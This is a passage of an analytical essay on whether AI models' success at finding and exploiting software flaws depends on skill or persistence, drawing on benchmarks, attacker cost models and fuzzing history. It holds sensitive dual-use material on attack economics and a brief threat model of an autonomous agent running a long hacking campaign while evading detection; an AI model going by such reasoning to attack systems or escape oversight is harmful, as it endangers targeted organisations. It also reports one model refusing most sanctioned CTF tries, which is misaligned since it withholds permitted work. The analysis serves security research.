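Two other security companies tested the showcased bugs with publicly available models and reached different conclusions. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) asked each of five models eight times to find the vulnerability in a whole file. No run gave a completely correct account of either bug, and the models did better when they saw only the relevant function. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more methodical search, in which the model under test divided the file into chunks and a separate agent examined each chunk.

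Both companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table counts OpenBSD runs that found the full cause, and FreeBSD runs whose main finding was the right function with at least part of the cause.

| Test | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Semgrep, function only | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
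| Vidoc, file in chunks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Opus 4.6 failed on the OpenBSD bug in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but succeeded in all three of Vidoc's, which split the work into chunks. Both used the same model, so Semgrep's result was not the best the model could do. The two companies also used different prompts and tools, so chunking may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.4 never gave the full cause of the bug in either company's tests, as one would expect if it lacked the necessary skill. Its three failures in Vidoc's tests alone would be compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, but its sixteen failures in Semgrep's tests make such a high rate unlikely, at least under Semgrep's conditions.

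Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, concluded that models work better with a conventional scanner to direct them. Vidoc, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, concluded that the workflow matters more than access to a particular model. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms its agents raised.

Experience with larger codebases supports dividing up the work. The internet company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that one agent session can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before its context window fills up. Cloudflare got better coverage by giving many agents narrow questions, and other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs when it ran them the same way.

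Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an AI research group, found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a given budget. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so greater spending could explain much of the increase. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview could find, but the result may instead mean that curl had few flaws left.

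Skill also varies by type of flaw, so "intelligence" is too simple a name for the limit. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Semgrep compared 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws they found for one type of access-control mistake. Mythos came 15th, behind a model that anyone can download and that cost $4.29 a run. The comparison was not quite even, because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method and had it look for many types of flaw at once.

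Sanfilippo is therefore right that some flaws stay out of a model's reach in practice, but wrong to treat that reach as a fixed property of the model. Which flaws a model can find also depends on how someone divides up the search and checks the results. Many serious bugs, including the one in FreeBSD, are within reach of models far weaker than Mythos Preview.

### Exploits need more skill

The third objection to Fort's tests was that finding a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. Fort had asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD bug, including how they would handle the shortage of space. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested other approaches that looked plausible, but nobody tested them. Fort accepts that a model like Mythos Preview may have a real advantage in exploiting bugs, but argues that defenders need exploits less often than they need bugs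 found and fixed.

Cloudflare saw the same division when models examined its own code. Other leading models would find an interesting bug, explain well why it mattered, and then stop. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and run code to check that it worked.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get between those two stages. It used 41 known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with V8's normal protections left on. Each agent received a description of the bug and the official fix, and had up to 300 rounds of thinking and tool use. The eight publicly available models could usually reach the faulty code, and they routinely caused crashes. Only one of them, GPT-5.5, managed to run code of its choice, on a single bug and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Coaching during the run did not get any other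 public model that far. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 of the 41 bugs.

The gap was much smaller in *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). One likely reason is that the main *ExploitGym* tests switched off standard protections, according to Epoch AI. If so, greater skill matters most against well-defended software.

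A weaker model can also get further with human help. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile account of the launch, points out that Opus 4.6 had written two working exploits for the FreeBSD bug nine days before Anthropic's announcement. It wrote them in about four hours, as part of a project by the security firm Calif.io. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.6 could exploit the bug but say it needed human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not.

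The evidence that skill sets the limit is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Even for exploits, nobody in the dispute gave a weaker model thousands of tries at each well-defended target, so weaker models might still succeed very rarely where the tests recorded no successes. Mythos Preview's lead may also have been short. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and placed the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On that estimate, the trend would have caught up around November 2026. Faster access matters in Sanfilippo's forecast because a better model helps its users most before others have one like it.

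### Weaknesses in cryptography

The bugs in OpenBSD and FreeBSD were mistakes in programs. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, can also have weaknesses in the methods themselves, so a program that implements a weak method correctly is still insecure.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two such results from Mythos Preview. One was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the HAWK research took the model about 60 hours.

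Persistence is less useful when it is hard to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle improvement such as the AES result is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

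In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

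These findings support Sanfilippo's view more strongly than the OpenBSD bug does. As the companies note, people come to trust a cryptographic system after repeated attempts to break it fail, so widely used cryptography has already withstood persistent attacks by skilled people. Both companies found the weaknesses with models newer than those they had released, which suggests that they succeeded because the models were better. But the companies have not disclosed how many attempts or how much computing power the work took, and a very large search may have contributed.

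Computing power may matter even more for turning the findings into attacks. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies had discussed this research privately with the US government. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. In that case, an attacker with a model skilled enough to find the weakness would still need the money to exploit it.

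## Two further views: cost decides, or attackers are limited by other things

An attacker can pay for more attempts or for a better model. Some researchers therefore treat persistence and skill as two ways to buy the same result, and ask which combination is the cheapest way to break into a system. Others argue that attackers already had more weak targets than they could profit from, so they weren't limited by persistence or skill.

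### Cost per success

The first view relies on cost per success, which is the total cost of all tries divided by the number that succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits the measure to Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities and proposed it as a guide to whether an attack is economically feasible. If a try costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. By this measure, halving the cost of a try helps an attacker as much as doubling its probability of success.

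In a hypothetical example, a weak agent makes 50 tries at $2 each, a strong agent makes two tries at $60 each, and each agent succeeds once. The success costs $100 with the weak agent and $120 with the strong one, so the weak agent is cheaper despite failing 49 times.

Real price differences can be much larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared what two models cost to run on hacking tasks that both solved on every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, cost $0.28.

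*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on 39 CTF challenges, with three tries at each and a spending limit per try. The table gives the cost of all tries divided by the number that succeeded. The paper's figures are three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved per round.

| Model and limit per try | Success rate | Tool calls per try | Cost per success |
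|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 94.1% | 21 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 | 86.4% | 145 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 | 76.1% | 96 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | 76.2% | 24 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 | 9.4% | 1 | $0.14 |

With the lower limit, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved as many challenges as Claude Opus 4.8 at a third of the cost, but made four times as many tool calls. This is good evidence that a cheap model can replace some skill with persistence. A more skilled model can also be better value, since GPT-5.5 solved far more challenges and cost only slightly more per success.

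GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success because it refused on 106 of its 117 tries, and a refusal costs almost nothing. A low figure can therefore come from a model that is of little use to an attacker. Cost per success also has no finite value for a task that a model never solves, so it can compare only agents that have some chance of success, and it doesn't remove the skill ceiling.

### Why the cost falls and then rises

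Cost per success also depends on when the attacker gives up on a run. AISI and Irregular expected this cost to fall and then rise as the budget per run grew, and they found this pattern on difficult tasks. Almost every run stops before it can succeed if the budget is very small, but if it is very large, much of the money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal error, followed a useless idea or met a problem it cannot solve.

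Suppose an attacker starts 100 runs of a task and stops each one when it succeeds or reaches a spending limit. The first 20 successes cost an average of $3 each, the next ten $7 each, and the last five $30 each.

| Limit per run | Successes | Cost of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $460 | $23 |
| $10 | 30 | $830 | $28 |
| $50 | 35 | $3,530 | $101 |

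Of these limits, $5 gives the lowest cost per success. An attacker with many similar targets would do best to abandon a run at about $5 and start another. Restarting also makes sense against a single target if the remaining runs fail because of early bad luck, but it won't help if the task is beyond the model.

Kassianik and colleagues' results for DeepSeek v4 Flash appear to lie on the rising part of such a curve. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added about 12 successes and $18.45 in costs, or about $1.53 for each extra success, more than four times the average cost at the lower limit. An attacker who had run out of easier targets might still pay that, because it is far less than many break-ins are worth. The lowest point of the curve is therefore a poor guide to how much a determined attacker would spend.

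### An agent against a human expert

In April 2026, Rob Bowley calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a person could have completed AISI's simulated attack more cheaply than Mythos Preview, which had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley started from a Claude Opus 4.6 run that used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, and Bowley assumed it needed more tokens for the harder steps near the end. This gave roughly $880 per attempt and $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert working for 14 hours at British rates would have cost $1,750 to $2,625.

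The estimate for Mythos Preview seems too high. AISI limited every run to 100 million tokens, so the model could not have used more tokens than the $80 run did. AISI later estimated that a full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At five times that, a Mythos Preview run would cost about $425 if the model read and wrote text in similar proportions. Breunig's figure of $12,500 is far higher, probably because it leaves out the discounts that developers give on text an agent rereads at each step.

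The estimate for the human may be too low. AISI's report on Mythos Preview estimated the work at 20 hours, which would cost $2,500 to $3,800 at Bowley's rates. The next table applies both corrections and adds later results and prices.

| Case | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 in 10 | about $2,900 |
| Corrected for the token limit | $425 | 3 in 10 | about $1,420 |
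| Newer version of Mythos Preview | $425 | 6 in 10 | about $710 |
| Same success rate at Mythos 5.2 prices | $136 | 6 in 10 | about $230 |

The success rate in the third row comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The last row assumes that Mythos 5.2 does only as well as the newer Mythos Preview. Even at Bowley's $880 per attempt, a success rate of 6 in 10 gives a cost per success of about $1,470, which is below Bowley's range for the human. Later results therefore reverse the comparison, and the original model was probably already cheaper than an expert.

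A less reliable model could compete on price too. CAISI (2026), a US government body that tests AI models, reported with AISI that Kimi K3 finished the same simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts. At that rate, Kimi K3 would match the newer Mythos Preview's cost per success if each Kimi K3 run cost about $71.

These sums cover only model fees. The agent faced no defenders and started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. On the other hand, Bowley assumes that a human expert would succeed every time, which makes the expert look cheaper. An attacker can also start a hundred agents on the same day but would struggle to hire a hundred experts.

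### Which stages become cheaper

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) calls this shortage of experts "attacker scarcity" and, like Ptacek, argues that it has protected many organisations. If models make the expert's work cheap, attackers could target even a software company with 50 employees. Large organisations would face a larger number of serious attempts at the same time, and their analysts could get more alerts than they can check.

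Irregular thinks a model can have this effect without carrying out a whole attack. A human can direct the operation and use the model only for the steps that used to require a specialist. A test that counts only complete attacks may therefore miss the change. Irregular's example is a task called Spell Bound, in which an agent must find a flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and use it to forge signatures. Irregular says tasks like this recently marked the boundary between leading models and real experts. The example is evidence of skill, but Irregular does not say what it cost, so the claim that such work is now cheap enough to use on ordinary companies needs other support.

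Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to measure the change in cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main risk is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that have been slow, expensive or dependent on experts. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. Their basket contains seven typical kinds of attack, which they chose with the help of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

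Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks in each kind of attack, meaning the stages attackers find hardest. They use records of real break-ins and experts' estimates of relative costs, and acknowledge that any such estimate is partly subjective. They then test how much a model reduces the time or expertise a bottleneck requires, how reliably it does so, and whether it can repeat the work on many targets. The results contribute to a "cost differential score" for the model.

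How much a model saves an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it makes cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $100,000: $80,000 to find and exploit a flaw, $15,000 to move through the network and $5,000 for everything else. A model that eliminates the last cost saves only 5%. A model that cuts the first by 90% reduces the total to $28,000. Moving through the network is then the largest cost, and further improvement in finding and exploiting flaws can save at most $8,000.

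The framework separates "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the speed and number of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges, and concluded that models mainly added speed and scale. That conclusion describes models from early 2025, but researchers can still use the method with newer ones.

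A basket used to measure inflation becomes outdated when one product gets much cheaper and people buy more of it. The basket of attacks could become outdated in the same way, because attackers may switch to kinds of attack that were once too expensive to appear in the records. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket, which would help, but it would still lag behind attackers who change quickly.

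### Staying on course as a skill

An attacker can buy persistence with a larger budget only if the agent uses that budget well. According to AISI, until late 2025 many models soon stopped improving as their budgets grew, because they lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models usually do better at large budgets. Part of what looks like persistence is therefore a skill that earlier models lacked.

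Small differences in reliability matter more the longer an attack lasts. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that ruins the operation, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 hours without one, but only a 3% chance of getting through two weeks of continuous work. Halving the hourly risk raises the two-week chance to about 19%. If each attempt cost the same, that would cut the average cost per success to less than a fifth.

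Low prices don't make up for an agent's failure to finish an attack. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the model didn't get as far on average as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier. GLM-5.2, another model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

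An agent that attacked well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help would need operational abilities as well as offensive ones. It would have to keep its own computers running, pay for them, coordinate its copies and avoid detection. CTF tasks measure almost none of this, so a model that solves them cheaply may still be unable to run a long campaign alone. A human operator could do some of that work, but this would take more labour and increase the risk of getting caught.

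### Why attackers leave weak targets alone

The other view starts from the many people attackers never harm. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, noted that nearly two billion people used the internet and many neglected basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. If attackers exploited every weakness they could, there should have been far more victims.

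Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained this with a model of an attacker's profit:

profit = *N* · *Y* · *V* − *C*(*N*)

Here *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* is the share of them who become victims, *V* is the average gain per victim, and *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking *N* people. Doubling *N* doubles the cost of a targeted attack, which requires work on each person, but less than doubles the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam.

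Mass attacks reach far more people than targeted attacks for the same money. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If it only broke even, it cost $2,800, which would pay an attacker at the US minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 people. The spammer reached about 900,000 times as many. In one experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for a personalised email and 16% for a generic one. That 4.5-fold improvement is far too small to make up for the difference in reach, so a targeted attacker needs victims who are worth much more than average and has to be able to identify them.

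Attackers could therefore persist across many targets with little effort long before AI agents existed. Herley said in a talk covered by Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) that with scalable attacks, "you attack everyone as often as possible." Attackers left people alone when exploiting a weakness took individual work on each target and the average person was not worth that work.

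In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. An attack on everyone has to be profitable on average, so many weak targets remain safe even though an attacker could profit from some of them.

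In the earlier formula, the average gain from a try, *p* times *V*, must exceed its cost, *c*. Dividing both by *p* shows that the cost per success must be lower than what a success earns. The two views share this arithmetic, but Herley includes costs that tests of hacking agents leave out.

One of these is the cost of finding a profitable target. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley's fuller account of the model, considers an attacker who needs one attack in 20 to pay when only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. The attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. A positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it. An attacker also has little chance to learn which signs work without first finding many profitable victims.

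Attackers also bear the cost of turning access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that banks cannot reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does, which would explain why such passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the balance they protect. If so, an agent that steals passwords more efficiently adds to a supply that already exceeds what criminals can use.

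There is also evidence that mass attackers ignore many of the vulnerabilities open to them. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers are slow to develop new exploits because each one takes a lot of work up front. Their model predicts that mass attackers will prefer a single vulnerability per software version and mostly choose ones that are easy to exploit, and these predictions held in records of about two million attacks. This supports Herley's claim that attackers did not lack opportunities. But agents can reduce the work of developing exploits, because they now write them well.

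### What changes when individual attention is cheap

Herley's argument depends on the price of an hour's work, which was about $7.25 at the minimum wage of the time. If an agent could do the same work for $0.25, an attacker with $2,800 could study 11,200 people for an hour each instead of 386. Spam would still reach about 31,000 times as many people for the same money, so targeted attacks would still cost more per person than mass ones. But if one target in 100 yields money, the cost per success would fall from $725 to $25, and every victim worth between $25 and $725 would become profitable to attack.

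Choosing targets well also becomes less important. The attacker who needed one success in 20 can now accept one in 580 for the same total cost. A sign used to identify profitable targets then has to be only about 17 times as common among them as among other targets, rather than 500 times, which is close to the figure for mammograms. A lower cost per target can therefore make an attack profitable even if the agent is no better than a person at choosing victims or breaking in.

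In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested a related idea, that models could find what was valuable in data an attacker had already stolen. They used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails had become public. Language models found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items they flagged were correct. A conventional search tool found just over 300, with just under 70% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run. The models cost $60 to $100, which is still less than $1 per employee for reading everything, a task no criminal could have paid a person to do.

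This weakens Herley's argument that value must be visible in advance, since an agent can break in first and look for value afterwards. It does less to help attackers turn access into money, because they still need a mule to move money out of a hacked bank account. Extortion avoids that problem because the victim sends the money. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* treated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one possible strategy with limits. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues were describing it as a popular and highly profitable business with an established market for its tools. Criminals who already have a way to collect payment stand to gain the most from cheaper break-ins.

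Competition among attackers may reduce some of the gain. Herley found signs that when many attackers pursue the same kind of victim, each victim becomes less valuable, as had apparently happened with access to email accounts and infected computers. If agents make personalised attacks as common as spam, people may learn to distrust them and stolen data may lose value. On Herley's account, break-ins would then rise much faster than criminals' earnings. If criminals instead earned much more from small organisations they once ignored, that would suggest that a shortage of expert attention had been their main limit.

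The need to make a profit limits only attackers who want money. A state that wants to get into one particular network may spend far more than any criminal could recover, and a vandal may be satisfied with the damage alone. Herley's economics is little help in judging which targets are safe from such attackers, and the agent's chance of getting in matters more than what the break-in would earn.

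## What fuzzing shows about search without understanding

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs to see which make it fail. Its simplest form requires no knowledge of how the program works, so its long history offers evidence of what persistence can find without skill. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on newer methods, traces random testing back to the 1950s.

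### Random characters against Unix

Fuzzing got its name after a thunderstorm in 1988. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) recounts that one of its authors was using an office computer from home over a telephone line during the storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, and these characters crashed common programs.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then did the same thing on purpose. They sent streams of up to 100,000 random characters to 88 of the standard programs that come with Unix, including editors, compilers and a mail program. A program failed if it crashed or stopped responding. On the six versions of Unix on which they tested more than one program, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed.

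A crash often means that a program has read or written memory it should not have touched, but someone still has to work out whether an attacker could exploit the error. Some of the errors fuzzing found were dangerous. One came from the same programming practice as a security hole used by the Internet worm of 1988, an early program that spread itself from machine to machine.

Some Unix developers already knew about the problem. In a message that McVoy (2022) quoted on a mailing list, Douglas McIlroy recalled that Dennis Ritchie, a co-creator of Unix, had once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the system's main directory. Many crashed, but according to McIlroy, nobody was surprised or started fixing them.

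Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the experiment on three modern systems in 2020 (*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, 2021). Nine of 74 programs failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). These rates were lower than in the original study but somewhat higher than in the group's studies from 1995, 2000 and 2006. The newest tests used inputs up to a thousand times as long as the original ones, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, some of the bugs had been in the code for years, and regular fuzzing, a technique from 1988, could have caught them much earlier. Even crude, persistent testing still finds flaws in code that nobody has tested this way.

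### How feedback guides the search

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. In 1995 Miller, Koski and colleagues fed random data to graphical programs and mostly exercised the code that handles incoming messages. When they made the data more like real mouse clicks and key presses, they reached deeper code and found more bugs. Imitating those events required some human knowledge of what valid input looks like.

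American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in 2013, gets deeper with much less of that knowledge. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* describes how AFL adds code that records each move from one place in the tested program's code to another. AFL takes a sample input, changes it at random and runs the program on it. If the run reaches new code, or runs familiar code noticeably more often, AFL saves the changed input to change again later. Otherwise it discards the input.

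A hypothetical example shows how much this helps. Suppose a program has a bug that only an input starting with four particular bytes can trigger, and each byte has 256 possible values. Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. Now suppose the program checks one byte at a time and runs new code after each correct one. A fuzzer that saves its progress and changes one of the four bytes at random on each try needs about 1,000 tries per byte, so it finishes in around four seconds.

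The fuzzer still has no information about what the bytes mean. It succeeds because the program reveals partial progress. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, three correct bytes produce the same record as none, and the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

Google used OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes important open-source software, to run this kind of search continuously. From December 2016, Google fuzzed its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that this had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects by 2020. Nobody had to understand those bugs to find them, but people did have to write the code that connects each program to a fuzzer, and then fix what it found.

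### When cheap tries beat clever ones

Testers can also analyse a program before choosing each input, for example by calculating which input would make it follow a particular path. This gives better tests but takes longer. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) shows when the extra time is worthwhile.

They divide all the inputs that a program can accept into *k* groups. The inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none, so one test per group is enough. Random testing takes one unit of time per test but may try the same group repeatedly. An ideal systematic method tries each group only once, but each test takes *c* units of time. If the groups are equally large, the expected share of errors that each method has found after *n* units of time is

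random: 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*

systematic: *n*/(*ck*), up to a maximum of 1.

Until the systematic method has tried every group, random testing is therefore ahead if

*c* > *n* / (*k* · [1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*]).

In one of Böhme and Paul's examples, a program has 1,000 groups, 15 of which reveal errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. The table gives the expected number of errors found.

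| Units of time | Random testing | Systematic testing |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8.3 | 6 |
| 1,600 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 15 |

Random testing leads at first because most of its tests reach new groups. It falls behind once most of them repeat old ones.

Böhme and Paul also derived a limit on how long a systematic test can take, relative to a random one, when groups differ in size. If the goal is to try enough groups to cover a share *x* of all possible inputs, random testing should get there first when a systematic test takes more than about 1/(*e* · *x* · (1 − *x*)) times as long as a random one, where *e* is roughly 2.718. For a share of 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41 milliseconds to compete.

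But an attacker rarely cares about covering most inputs, because one flaw in a tiny group may be enough. Suppose a program's inputs fall into 1,000 groups, and its only error is in a group that contains a billionth of them. A million random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. In the same time, the ideal systematic method would be certain to find it, even if each test took a thousand times as long. Fast random testing works better when errors are common, but analysis can be worth far more time per test when they are rare.

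Real tools fall short of the ideal method because nobody knows the groups in advance. Böhme and Paul therefore designed a combined method that starts with random tests and switches to systematic ones when the systematic tests should find more per unit of time. Across 24,000 simulation experiments, it did about as well as the better of the two methods or outperformed both.

### Why more machines find few new bugs

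It is easy to make a fuzzer more persistent, because more machines make more tries. To measure how much this helps, Böhme and Falk ran AFL and LibFuzzer, a similar tool from Google, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated extra machines by rescaling the recorded times, so that two machines did in half an hour what one had done in an hour. This assumes that machines share all their findings without delay, so in practice the same results would take more machines.

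Adding machines would greatly reduce the time needed to find the same bugs again. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 test runs crash, and 512 machines would have taken less than a minute. That result follows directly from how Böhme and Falk simulated the machines.

Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzers found roughly the same number of additional bugs in a fixed time, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of additional bugs. On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, a straight line relating vulnerabilities found to the number of doublings accounted for more than 97% of the variation.

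In a hypothetical case from Böhme and Falk, Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five additional critical bugs. An attacker running the same fuzzer for a month would then need about 250 million machines to find another five.

If each try has probability *p* of triggering a particular bug, the chance of finding it stays close to zero until the number of tries approaches 1/*p*, then rises quickly towards one. The number of bugs found therefore depends on how widely *p* varies from bug to bug. Suppose a program has six bugs, with probabilities of one in a thousand, one in ten thousand, and so on down to one in a hundred million. The fuzzer finds on average about 1.7 of them in 10,000 tries, 2.7 in 100,000 and 3.7 in a million. Each additional bug takes ten times as many tries because it is ten times as rare as the last.

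Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first packs contain mostly new cards and later ones mostly duplicates. The need for exponentially more machines arises because some bugs are much more likely to be found than others, which their data suggest is typical. It does not apply when only one bug remains, or when all are equally hard to find. For a particular bug, doubling the machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance is already high.

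On some programs, adding machines helped even less than the general rule predicts. In 45 minutes, 64 simulated machines covered no more of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, than eight did. This looks like the ceiling that Sanfilippo describes for language models, but progress can also resume after a flat stretch. On another program, libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the test, so Böhme and Falk let AFL run for 90 days. Progress came in two separate phases, and anyone who stopped after the first would have underestimated what the fuzzer could do.

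Böhme and Falk conclude that testers who have stopped finding bugs need better fuzzers more than extra machines. Security practitioners who discussed the results with them agreed. One said that better ways of changing inputs and better feedback can reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. Another said that fuzzing everything a little is probably a good way to find the easy bugs. In software that nobody has fuzzed, a little fuzzing finds most of the vulnerabilities that fuzzing can find.

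### Bugs that fuzzers missed and models found

FFmpeg, which many online services use to process video, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, and much of that testing is fuzzing. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in it.

FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered pieces and records which piece each part of the picture belongs to. It reserves one number to mean that a part belongs to no piece, but it sets no sensible upper limit on the piece numbers. In a frame with an extremely large number of pieces, one of them therefore receives the reserved number. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent part of the picture as belonging to that piece and writes data outside the memory it should use.

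According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem. That is a modest amount of testing, since a fuzzer making 1,000 tries a second could reach that number in under an hour and a half. Running the line triggers the flaw only if the frame has enough pieces. Real videos have only a handful per frame, so small random changes to them would almost never produce enough. Coverage feedback probably helped little, because additional pieces mostly run the same code again. A model that reads the code can identify both uses of the number and work out what kind of frame would make them collide.

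Carlini and colleagues regard the bug as evidence of a qualitative difference between language models and earlier tools. A tester who suspected the problem could write a fuzzer that generates frames with extreme numbers of pieces, and it might still find the flaw quickly, but that tester would already have had the necessary insight. The model also relied on persistence. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000, though it also found several other important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the 16-year-old flaw critical and expect it to be hard to exploit.

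An earlier case allows a closer comparison because the researchers also tried to find the bug by fuzzing. In October 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) described a vulnerability that the agent Big Sleep had found in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaw was in code that SQLite's developers had not yet officially released, so it had not survived years of testing, but SQLite's existing fuzzing had missed it.

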